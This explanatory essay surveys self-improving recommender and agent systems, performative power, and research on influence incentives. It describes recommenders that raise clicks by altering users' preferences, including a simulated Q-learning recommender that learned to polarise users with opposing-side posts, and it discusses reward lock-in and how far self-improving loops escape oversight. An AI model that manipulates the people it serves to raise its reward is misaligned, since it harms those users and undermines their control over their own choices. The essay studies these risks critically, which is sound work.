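# Goal-Directed, Self-Improving Algorithms and Their Growing Control over Human Decisions

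## What these algorithms are and how their control could grow

A goal-directed, self-improving algorithm is a computer program that works toward a set goal and uses feedback on its results to make lasting changes to itself. Recommendation feeds, advertising systems and some AI agents fit this description. The worry is that these programs may increasingly control people's decisions, even if nobody intends it.

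A news app's ranking system, for example, picks the articles at the top of each reader's screen, and the company retrains it every week to increase the number of minutes people spend reading. Minutes read is the system's *objective*, the quantity that training is meant to increase. The company presumably cares about something vaguer, such as whether readers think the app is worth keeping, but it uses minutes because it can count them. Minutes read is therefore also a *proxy*, a measurable objective that stands in for what the designers want but can diverge from it. The *feedback* comes from the app's logs of what people opened and how long they stayed. An *update* is a change to the ranking system in response to those logs, and *selection* is the step that determines which update readers get.

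### The improvement loop

Each week, engineers or other programs produce several modified versions of the current system. An evaluator, which might be a test on old logs or a live trial on a small share of readers, scores each version. The version with the highest score becomes the new system, its readers generate the next week's logs, and the process repeats. This works even if the program has no representation of what a reader is, because it requires only that the versions differ in score and that the highest-scoring one is kept.

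Write $S_t$ for the system in week $t$, $C_t$ for the candidate changes that week, and $J$ for the evaluator's score. Then

$$c_t^{*} = \arg\max_{c \in C_t} J(S_t + c), \qquad S_{t+1} = S_t + c_t^{*},$$

where $S_t + c$ means the current system with change $c$ applied. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, use a more general version in which the evaluator and the procedure that generates candidates carry a time subscript too, because either one may differ from round to round.

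Working systems usually add a hurdle. Huang, Feng and Wu (2026), in *Try Before You Evolve*, study recommenders whose training code a language model edits. An edit $a$ turns the current recipe $T_p$ into a new recipe $T_a$, and the new one takes over only if

$$Y(T_a) - Y(T_p) > \delta,$$

where $Y$ is ranking quality on a reserved group of users after full retraining and $\delta$ is a fixed margin. Most proposals fail this test. Across three earlier editing agents, only 37 of 90 retrainings produced an edit worth keeping. When Huang and colleagues gave several edits a short trial and retrained only the most promising one, the figure rose to 23 of 30, and picking at random among the same edits gave worse results on average. So a good deal of the improvement comes from the choosing, which means that whatever the evaluator measures, or fails to measure, shapes the system that comes out.

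YouTube already runs a loop of this kind. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built on Google's Gemini language models that propose changes to the video ranking model. A fast loop scores the proposals on logged data, and a slow loop tests the best ones on real users and measures business metrics. The agents run about a hundred experiments a week, compared with one to ten for human engineers. The engineers supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end.

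The agents may also edit the reward, the formula that turns user behaviour into the ranking model's training signal. This lets them rewrite the ranking model's objective, though people still choose the top-level metrics. One edit added a signal of whether the user is actively engaging with content. It raised a site-wide metric by 0.05% and a metric for the part of YouTube in question by 0.17%. Gains on a mature service are usually small, and on the site-wide metric the agents' improvements on average beat 64% of the hand-made launches of the previous six months.

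### Three forms of improvement

A program can improve its output without changing in any lasting way, which Gong and colleagues call local improvement. For example, a chatbot may draft a summary, criticise it and rewrite it, but nothing carries over when the conversation ends. Lasting adaptation carries the change into later use, as the news app's weekly retraining does. *Recursive self-improvement* changes the procedure by which later improvements are made or chosen. *RecHarness* (2026) describes a recommender-engineering system, AgentX, that turns the records of its own experiments into updates to the agents that run those experiments. The news app would also be recursively self-improving if a program could rewrite the weekly test or the code that proposes candidates.

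In practice, the line between lasting adaptation and recursive self-improvement is blurry, and researchers use the second label loosely. Huang and colleagues describe their loop as recursive self-improvement, but its edits can't change the evaluation code, and the rule for keeping an edit never changes. Only a memory of earlier rounds feeds into later proposals. YouTube's agents similarly improve the ranking model but not themselves, apart from a shared journal of past experiments. Under the stricter definition, both systems show lasting adaptation with a little recursion.

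Whether the evaluator can change matters because an outsider can inspect a fixed evaluator and work out what the loop is selecting for. If the evaluator can also change, inspecting it today is less useful for predicting what the loop will select for next year.

Gong and colleagues point out that how much of the loop runs without people is separate from how much the system can change about itself. A fully automatic system might only tune one number, while a system that rewrites its own code might need a person to approve each change.

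### What control over a decision means

The worry is about causal control. An algorithm controls a decision to the extent that changing the algorithm's behavior would change the decision. A test of the news app would keep the reader and the day's events the same, change the ranking, and measure how much, if at all, this changes what the reader reads, what they buy or how they vote.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turn this idea into a number for the firm that operates an algorithm:

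$$P = \sup_{f}\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} E\big[d(z_i, z_i^{f})\big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of users, and $f$ ranges over the changes the firm could make. $z_i$ is what user $i$ does now, $z_i^{f}$ is what the same user would do under change $f$, and $d$ measures the gap between them; $E$ averages over chance. Suppose $z$ is weekly minutes of political news. If the most disruptive ranking the firm could deploy would move users' totals up or down by an average of twelve minutes, the firm's performative power is twelve. Any single experiment gives a lower bound, since the formula takes the largest effect over all possible changes. An investigator does not need to know the firm's objective or whether the firm achieves it.

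Performative power belongs to the firm, however. How much of it passes to the algorithm depends on how far the firm lets the loop choose among the possible changes. A firm may also have this power without using it. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later overview, allows the concept to be used both to ask in advance what a platform could bring about and to measure afterwards what it did.

A person can have formal authority over a decision without controlling what is decided. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines a human in the loop as a person whose contribution the process needs to produce any decision at all. An editor who must press "publish" before the app's front page goes live meets that definition. But if the editor presses the button whatever the ranking puts there, the ranking determines what is on the page, even though nothing is published without the editor. *Decision-aid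 or Controller?* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which a human judge makes every ruling but an algorithm has "full control" over the judge, because for each case some recommendation would lead the judge to the ruling the algorithm is set to produce.

Control does not imply harm. A phone reminder that gets a patient to take a pill on time controls a decision, and the patient installed it for that purpose. But an app that leaks its users' data may hurt them badly without changing any of their choices. Whether control is bad depends on its purpose, whether the person would endorse it, and whether anyone can take it back.

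### How the worry developed

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes checkers programs that reviewed past games and reweighted the factors they used to evaluate moves. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, concluded that the programs had escaped their maker's "completely effective control". By this he meant only that the maker could no longer foresee what they would do.

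Wiener thought speed made this dangerous because people's criticism of a fast machine may come too late to prevent damage. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He therefore demanded that the purpose put into a machine be the one people really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Wiener also saw that someone can have authority without having control. A clever Greek slave with a less intelligent Roman master, he wrote, must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes.

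Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal four months later. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel was right about where the goals come from, but Wiener's argument still holds, and a machine needs no will to have control in the causal sense. The company alone chose the goal of raising reading minutes, yet it may have no idea what fifty rounds of selection for minutes will do to its front page or its readers.

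The British mathematician Irving John Good described recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he argued, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one, and so on, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

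"Unquestionably" is too strong. By definition, the machine can improve on human designs, but each further improvement could be harder than the last, and a series of shrinking gains would not be an explosion. Good called the work speculative, but he took the problem of control seriously. He had already wanted there to be only one such machine, under the United Nations, so that several would not come into conflict (Good, 1962).

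By 2018 the systems in question were ordinary commercial software. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, consider programs whose reward depends on what a user does. The program acts, say by recommending a video; the user responds, which both reveals something about the user and fixes the program's reward; the cycle repeats. In their idealised model, the program picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility in the current state $s$,

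$$EU(a, s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid a, s)\, U(a, s'),$$

and here the next state $s'$ includes the user's behaviour. A program that maximises this sum therefore gains by bringing about whichever behaviour pays.

Burr and colleagues classify the ways algorithms can influence users by how each affects the user's choice. Coercion removes options, such as by making a reader sit through an advertisement to reach an article. Deception misrepresents what an option is worth, and clickbait is the standard example. Trading offers something that benefits both sides. Nudging exploits predictable biases through defaults, ordering or timing. They also describe "second-order effects", which are lasting changes in a user's beliefs or desires that nobody designed.

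Burr and colleagues discuss an experiment that shows why the proxy matters. Researchers trained a model on which headlines the audiences of six news outlets, including the BBC, clicked most, then used it to rank 33 outlets by their appeal to BBC readers. Three tabloids, the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Sun*, ranked above the BBC. Burr and colleagues suggest that such systems may learn what people cannot resist instead of what they want, though they judged the evidence insufficient for the more serious charge that these systems cause addiction. Their suggestion is plausible, but the ranking is extrapolated from headlines, and the same readers kept choosing the BBC.

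### Four routes to control

An algorithm can gain control by *changing what people want or believe*. Suppose some rankings give readers a stronger taste for outrage, and readers with that taste stay longer. Those rankings will score better and the loop will keep them, even if no engineer proposed changing anyone's taste. Each round of training also uses logs that earlier rounds helped shape, so the effect can grow. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made this argument against systems that maximise clicks.

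It can also *steer individual decisions through advice* without changing people's tastes. Repetition helps because each response shows which wording, default or timing works on which person. Burr and colleagues cite experiments on 3.5 million people in which advertisements matched to personality drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones.

People may simply hand decisions over to algorithms, which gives the algorithms more control whether people do it out of good sense or laziness. It makes sense to rely on a system that has become faster and more accurate, and the YouTube engineers who now take part only at the start and end of the process are not being foolish. Wiener, less charitably, attributed the danger of machines getting the upper hand to "intellectual laziness" in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World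 Report.

Finally, a system can *gather resources and options*, such as money, computing power, data, and permissions. Good remarked in passing that a machine might improve itself "by acquiring new equipment", and better equipment would speed up the next improvement. The news app's ranker cannot do this on its own. How much this route matters depends on agency, the degree to which a system pursues long-term goals by means it chooses itself.

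Self-improvement can strengthen all four, but it doesn't have to. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can do about as well by fitting its model to the data it already has as by steering people. In their market model, a monopoly that can personalise its decisions has the most power, while competition between just two firms offering perfect substitutes can reduce that power to zero. If the news app's readers could switch to an equally good rival at no cost, the company might retrain its ranker every week for years and only get better at predicting what they already like.

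## When a stated goal rewards changing people

A system that earns a point for every click can raise its score by finding articles a reader already likes, and it may also be able to do so by changing what the reader likes. Stuart Russell makes a version of this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). He writes that the solution to maximising clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", and he rejects the answer most people would guess, which is to present things the user likes to click on. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a 2021 question on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage at length.

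A ranking system rewarded for clicks can get more of them from a reader whose choices are more predictable. Suppose a reader of the news app clicks on half of the political articles and half of the sports articles that appear. Whichever subject the system puts first, it gets one click for every two articles. If the reader comes to click on nine in ten political articles and no sports articles, their average interest across the two subjects falls from 50% to 45%, but the system can show only politics and get clicks on 90% of the articles. Predictability helps the system only when the reader reliably clicks on something it can supply, because a reader who never clicks on anything is also perfectly predictable.

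Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. These are large effects to attribute to one mechanism, which requires that extreme users click more predictably, that a feed can make people more extreme, and that the algorithms in use have learned to do so.

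The forum post's author accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people to meet its goal, but doubts that the systems of the time did. Changing people is hard, and any gain from it could be too small to distinguish from noise, or trivial compared with the gain from showing people what they want now. The author also distinguishes changing people's preferences from giving them information. A video site that introduces someone to a new channel makes them more likely to click on that channel's later videos, but it may not have changed what they want.

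Russell's argument also depends on time. Changing a reader usually reduces clicks at first and increases them later, so a goal that counts only the next click doesn't reward it. Determining when the later gain exceeds the early loss requires a model in which the reader can change over time.

### A model in which the person can change

Engineers commonly describe a system that acts over time as a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states $s$, such as summaries of a reader's recent clicks, and a set of actions $a$, such as the articles the app could show next. Transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of each next state, and a reward function $R$ might pay 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and the system's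 task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right].$$

The *horizon* $H$ is the number of steps over which the system counts rewards. A *myopic* system has $H = 1$, so it counts only the present reward.

The function $R$ never changes, which is awkward if it is supposed to represent what a person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, therefore give the person a state too. Russell is one of the five authors. They write $\theta$ for the person's "cognitive state", which covers whatever affects how the person judges the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the transition rule becomes

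$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

so an action can change the person as well as the situation.

Now the same action can get two different scores, depending on which version of the person does the scoring. An engineer who wants a single total has to pick one. The *real-time* objective scores each step by the person's state at that step, and the *initial-reward* objective scores every step by the state the person started in. With $x_t$ for everything that happens at step $t$ (the state, the action and the state that follows), the two totals are

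$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(x_t), \qquad U_{IR} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(x_t).$$

Few engineers make this choice knowingly. Carroll and colleagues argue that it usually follows from their training method. A recommender that maximises total clicks over time comes closest to the real-time objective, because each click comes from the reader as he or she is at that moment. Some engineers instead fit a model of what a person wants, freeze it, and use it to train the system, which on one interpretation comes closest to the initial-reward objective.

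An *influence incentive* is the gain a system can make on its objective by changing people instead of serving them as they are. Carroll and colleagues use a slightly wider test, in which an incentive exists if every optimal policy makes $\theta$ follow a different path than it would if the system did nothing. This test also catches side effects. If an objective rewarded a system only for acting at random, and random actions happened to shift people's tastes, that would count as an incentive even though the shift added nothing to the system's reward.

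The test also needs a clear definition of "doing nothing", even though a feed always has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news as the default and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example has one person, Bob, and a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a believer by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

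Natural Bob scores a conspiracy theory at -100. Bob the believer scores it at +100 and scores the system doing nothing at -100. A reasonable figure for natural Bob's score when the system does nothing is +10, since Carroll and colleagues use it in a second example they call mathematically identical.

Suppose the system shows conspiracy theories at every step. Bob is still his natural self at the first exposure, so it scores -100. By the second exposure he is a believer, so it scores +100 and brings the total to zero. The third adds another +100. The running totals are:

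| Steps counted | Always show, real-time scoring | Always do nothing | Always show, scored by natural Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -100 | +10 | -100 |
| 2 | 0 | +20 | -200 |
| 3 | +100 | +30 | -300 |

With real-time scoring, influence scores $100H - 200$ over $H$ steps and doing nothing scores $10H$, so influence scores higher once $H$ exceeds about 2.2, which means from three steps onwards. If doing nothing scored zero per step instead of +10, the two would tie at two steps, and influence would still score higher from the third. The system also never gains by stopping, because the believer would score the stop at -100.

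Carroll and colleagues argue that defending Bob's conversion because he ends up happy assumes a later Bob's +100 can cancel an earlier Bob's -100, as if the two used the same scale. Natural Bob could put a bigger number on his objection so that no amount of later enjoyment could outweigh it, but the believer could then raise his number too, and so on without end.

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana hates the nudges, while energised Diana is glad of them and wants more. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, yet many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. No rule based only on the numbers can do both. The model can therefore show that a system gains by changing someone, but whether the change wrongs that person depends on facts the model leaves out. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats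 preference change as natural and identifies the problem as large or rapid shifts driven mainly by the system, especially those that leave the person worse off.

The numbers in Bob's example also discourage converting him more than clicks would. A system that learns only from clicks cannot record a -100. It would log natural Bob's disgust as a missed click, the same as mild boredom, so the early penalty for converting him could look very small.

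### Judging every step by the first preferences

An obvious fix is to use only natural Bob's judgment. Every exposure then scores -100, even if Bob has come to enjoy it, so the system does best by doing nothing. It has no reason to convert him, because his approval after conversion no longer counts.

The repair works because Bob started out in a state that most people would trust. If the system first meets him as a believer, the same objective makes it show him conspiracy theories at every step. If Bob then drifts back to his natural views, he will want the system to stop, but the objective still uses the believer's scores, so the optimal policy is to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

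They give a more realistic case in which a therapy chatbot records what Charlie wants at the start of treatment and then trains to satisfy those preferences. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Updating the record periodically won't necessarily help, because someone the system has kept in one state may ask to stay in it.

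This objective can also push someone away from the preferences it is meant to respect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry would make him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition motivates him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at -10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved. The result would be the same however low the later Derek's scores were.

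Fixing the system's goal to a person's initial preferences removes its reason to win their later approval, but the system can still change the person for other reasons. This approach also lets those initial preferences permanently override what the person wants later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either permits influence that people may not want or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

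### Long and short horizons

The Bob example suggests the simpler precaution of keeping the horizon short. A theorem in the same paper partly supports this.

The theorem covers a world with finitely many states and actions, in which nothing happens by chance. The person has two possible cognitive states, the original $\theta_0$ and an altered $\theta_1$. The system can reach a situation in which one particular action switches the person from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, and nothing can switch them back. Finally, some policy must do better on average after the switch than any policy could do without it:

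$$\bar r(\pi, s_1, \theta_1) \;-\; \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) \;>\; \epsilon.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average real-time reward per step over an endless run, $s_0$ is the starting state, $s_1$ is the state just after the switch, $\Pi_0$ contains the policies that never make the switch, and $\epsilon$ is a positive number. Under these conditions, every policy that is optimal for real-time reward will change the person if the horizon is long enough. This is because reaching the switch gives up a fixed amount of reward, while the advantage afterwards keeps accumulating and must eventually exceed that loss.

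Suppose a typical reader of the news app spends 100 minutes a week reading. A new ranking that favors outrage puts readers off at first, cutting this to 70 minutes for four weeks, but it gives them a lasting taste for outrage that then raises it to 110. Each reader spends 120 fewer minutes reading over the first four weeks and 10 more each week after that, so the company breaks even sixteen weeks after the change. It would reject the ranking if it looked at only the first week of reading, but keep it if it looked at a full year, over which the net gain is 360 minutes per reader.

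The theorem's conditions are strict, whereas real readers change their minds for many reasons and often change them back. Even Bob doesn't meet the conditions, because he returns to his old views whenever the system does nothing, although his case depends on the same pattern of early loss and later gain. The theorem also gives no general figure for how long is long enough. It applies to welcome influence too. For example, a language course that becomes more rewarding as the student learns to love the language could meet every condition.

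Short horizons create their own problem by favouring clickbait, which gets a click now but loses trust later. A myopic system counts the click but not the lost trust, so it picks the misleading headline whenever the reader is still trusting enough to fall for it. A system with a longer horizon would account for disillusioned readers clicking less and would show ordinary news instead. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, and Carroll and colleagues report that it tested the idea successfully. Similarly, according to *Constructive Alignment*, a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment may show more and more short, fast, high-stimulation content.

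A longer horizon that removes clickbait may reward something worse, which is building addictive habits in users. Building a habit takes many steps, so a system that optimizes only for immediate reward can't learn that doing so increases its reward, but a system that optimizes over months might.

The danger also doesn't simply rise or fall as a system plans further ahead. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed cases, doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step and continuing below zero. A system chooses influence if it plans six to fifteen steps ahead, but not if it plans five or at least sixteen. An engineer who tested only a few horizons could easily miss this range.

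### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policies from models whose workings they knew, but a real recommender has only its logs to learn from. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) tested whether a learning algorithm could find such a policy from clicks alone.

They begin with two students, Alice and Bob (a different Bob from the conspiracy theorist). Both have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender's records of the two are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Their interest in politics is a hidden variable that recommendations can change. A recommendation can therefore affect later clicks by changing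 the user's opinions. The reward rule stays at one point per click, and only the user's chance of clicking changes. Carroll and colleagues would describe this as a change in the person's reward function, but the incentive is the same under either description.

In the simulation, a recommender shows each of five users thirty political posts in a row, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each. The users differ in how likely they are to click on posts from each source. The strongly left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of centrist and right-wing posts. The others are a moderately left-wing user, a centrist, and two right-wing users whose click rates mirror those of the left-wing users.

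Kasirzadeh and Evans also allowed for users to change. Each time a left-wing or right-wing user sees a post from the opposing side, the chance that the user clicks on posts from their own side increases on average, up to a limit of 75%. They based this on studies that found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

The recommender starts each run with a random user and no information about that user's views. Its only inputs are how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked. It learns by *Q-learning*, a method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state and corrects the estimates as results come in.

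The trained recommender showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist posts for most of the first quarter of the run, which identified their leaning. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, although they rarely clicked on them. For most of the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whom the built-in effect could not polarise, the recommender mostly showed what the user already liked.

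A rough calculation shows why this increases total clicks. When the strongly left-wing user's recommender replaces eight left-wing posts with right-wing ones, it loses about 2.4 clicks. If those eight posts push the user to the 75% limit, the last fifteen posts get about 11 clicks instead of 6.

The pattern recurred each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the recommender, and it also appeared with four users the recommender had not been trained on. So the recommender had learned to infer which way a user leaned and choose the provocation accordingly, rather than just repeat a fixed sequence of posts, even though it was never given the information that users had opinions.

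Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the learner with a crude policy that picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then stayed with whichever had the best click rate. This policy got a similar number of clicks, which they find worrying because the learner kept settling on polarisation when a safer policy would have done about as well. But ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, so the crude policy also polarised people a little and then gained clicks from it. The comparison therefore can't show how many clicks a recommender would get if it left opinions alone.

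The larger limitation is that the experimenters wrote the influence incentive into the simulation's code, which makes users more profitable when they see opposing posts. The recommender also had only three sources and five people to learn about. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a form of Q-learning that provably converges towards the best policy, but industrial recommenders mostly use a version with neural networks, which has no such guarantee. The simulation is good evidence that a learner can find and use an influence incentive without being told about it, but only weak evidence about what happens on a real platform, as Kasirzadeh and Evans more or less say themselves. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) raises the same concern about simulations in general, whose assumptions may not hold outside them. Experiments on real users have not settled the matter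 either, since even large ones reach opposite conclusions.

### From an incentive to a deployed system

Russell's passage blurs a distinction that Kasirzadeh and Evans make between learnable and exploited tampering. Tampering is *learnable* if the system could earn more reward by changing users' opinions, even if it never discovers how. A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on opinions.

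A system can discover that changing people raises its reward only if it counts rewards far enough ahead, and many recommenders don't. *RecoMind* (2025), which describes a method for training recommenders to look beyond the next click, calls the switch from conventional training costly and risky for industrial systems, but reports growing interest in long-term methods. Its own method optimises what happens within a single visit, which leaves little time to change anyone's politics. Facebook has gone somewhat further. One reply to the forum question points to its experiments with a neural-network form of Q-learning for deciding when to send notifications, but adds that a method that considered only immediate rewards might have worked as well.

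Designing a ranking model to count only the next click does not necessarily remove the incentive to change users. If a company keeps whichever version scores best over a three-month trial, it favours versions whose effects on users raise the score within those three months. Training can therefore bring out an incentive that the designers thought they had excluded.

The next obstacle is noise in the data. Showing people what they already want produces a large, immediate gain, while changing them produces a small, delayed one that is hard to separate from the effects of everything else in their lives. Nothing outside the feed affected the simulated users, so the delayed gain was much easier to find. Better learning algorithms and more data should weaken this obstacle, so the forum author's doubt about the systems of 2021 was reasonable but may not apply to later ones. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues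 still listed it as an open question whether real recommenders of this kind learn to exert harmful long-term influence.

A feed's content alone can't show whether the system selects it because it changes people. If a feed is full of extreme political content, Russell's explanation is that such content makes users more predictable later. But it may also attract more clicks today, in which case a myopic system would choose it too, even if nobody's opinions ever changed. The feed may also be wrong about what interests people. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study which found that the "For You" feed on X treats outrage as interest, an error that can occur even with users who never change.

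Evidence collected over time can also mislead. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) considers a temporary campaign that shows users more of a kind of content they had rarely seen. Engagement can stay higher after the campaign ends. This could reflect a lasting change in taste, but the users' responses also gave the recommender new data about tastes they may have had all along, and the feed changed as a result. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to measure what people want separately from what the feed shows them.

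Conversely, a system can change people without having any incentive to do so. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes how US politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. A ranking system that counts only the next click could cause this by rewarding the posts that people stop to read.

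## What separates a narrow optimiser from an agent

A feed ranker that raises its score by changing its readers can change them only by putting some posts above others. A program that can run code, send messages and spend money has many more ways to raise its score, and it may take dozens of steps before a person looks at any of them. Researchers say such a program has more *agency*, which most of them treat as a matter of degree.

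### Four characteristics

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik et al., 2023) lists four characteristics, each a matter of degree, that tend to increase agency, especially in combination. *Underspecification* means a system can reach a goal without instructions for doing so. *Directness of impact* means its actions affect the world with no person in between. *Goal-directedness* means it acts as if built to achieve a particular measurable objective. *Long-term planning* means it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

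Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system takes the topic and returns the review, so the user never decides which papers are relevant.

Five familiar kinds of system compare roughly as follows:

| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
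|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | High, but only within the rules of chess | Low: its moves affect a game | Very high: winning | High, but only until the game ends |
| Spam filter | Low: it sorts mail into two folders | High: it moves mail without asking | Moderate: few sorting errors | None: it treats each message separately |
| Feed ranker | Moderate: it finds its own ways to raise clicks, but only by ordering posts | High: nobody reviews the order | High: clicks or minutes | Usually low, higher if it counts later rewards |
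| Chatbot | High: one request allows many answers | Low to moderate: a person reads the answer and decides what to do | Mixed: training rewards approval, users set the task | Low to moderate, within a conversation |
| Coding agent | High: it gets a bug report and chooses the steps | High if it can run commands and change files | High: finishing the task or passing the tests | Moderate to high: many steps that build on each other |

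A system can rate high on one characteristic and still have little agency. The spam filter acts without asking anyone, but it only moves mail. Chan and colleagues similarly call factory robots autonomous but not agentic, because they can run for a long time without an operator but affect only the product they are making.

The chess engine is harder to classify because it has a clear goal, plans many moves ahead and chooses its own means. It seems harmless mainly because its actions affect only the game. Chan and colleagues' list does not separately include how much of the world a system's actions can affect, though this probably matters as much as planning does for control over people's decisions.

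Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, not to claim that software is conscious or morally responsible. They model it on the relationship between an employer and an employee, in which the employer sets the task, the employee knows things the employer doesn't, and a court can still hold the employer liable for negligent hiring.

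### Measuring goal-directedness

A developer can usually tell from a system's design whether a person has to approve its actions. Goal-directedness is harder to check, because a system may act as if it had an objective that nobody gave it.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a test based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. An investigator picks a candidate goal, works out how a system pursuing it would behave, and checks how much better this predicts the system's actual behaviour than random guessing does.

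The prediction has to allow for incompetence, since a clumsy system can have a goal too. For a single decision with $n$ options, MacDermott and colleagues use the family of policies

$$\pi_{\beta}(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta E[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta E[U \mid d', s]}},$$

where $s$ is what the system observes, $d$ is its decision and $U$ is the candidate goal, written as a utility function. With $\beta = 0$ the policy is random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best option more reliably. At each level of success, this policy is the most random one that achieves it, so it assumes nothing about the system beyond the goal and the level of competence. The score of an actual policy $\pi$, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is

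$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; E_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi_{\beta}(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, equally likely to be on the left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The mouse sees the cheese and runs toward it 80% of the time. The best-fitting $\beta$ is $\log 2$, which gives an 80% probability that the mouse runs toward the cheese. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this prediction is $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 \approx -0.50$, compared with $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$ for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs toward the cheese scores 0.69, and one that ignores it scores zero.

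A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental, and consistent avoidance is not accidental. They prove that multiplying the utilities by a constant doesn't change the score, and that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect.

The maximum score rises with the number and size of the decisions, because a longer record can hold more evidence. Ten independent choices like the mouse's would allow a score of up to 6.9. A chess engine could therefore score higher than a spam filter just because a chess game has many moves.

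Another of their theorems applies to influence over people. If a system's decisions are connected to a later outcome only through certain intermediate variables, the system must look at least as goal-directed toward those variables as toward the outcome. Suppose, for example, that this week's ranking can affect next year's reading time only through readers' habits. A ranker that steers toward next year's reading time must then also look as if it steers toward some pattern of habits, and an investigator could check for that without waiting a year.

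MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it. The score fell toward zero as they made the agent act at random more often. They also enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and scored the best policy each time. The score for the true goal fell because more policies did well by luck. But the score stayed high when the algorithm could search for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behaviour, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal than the real one explained this better.

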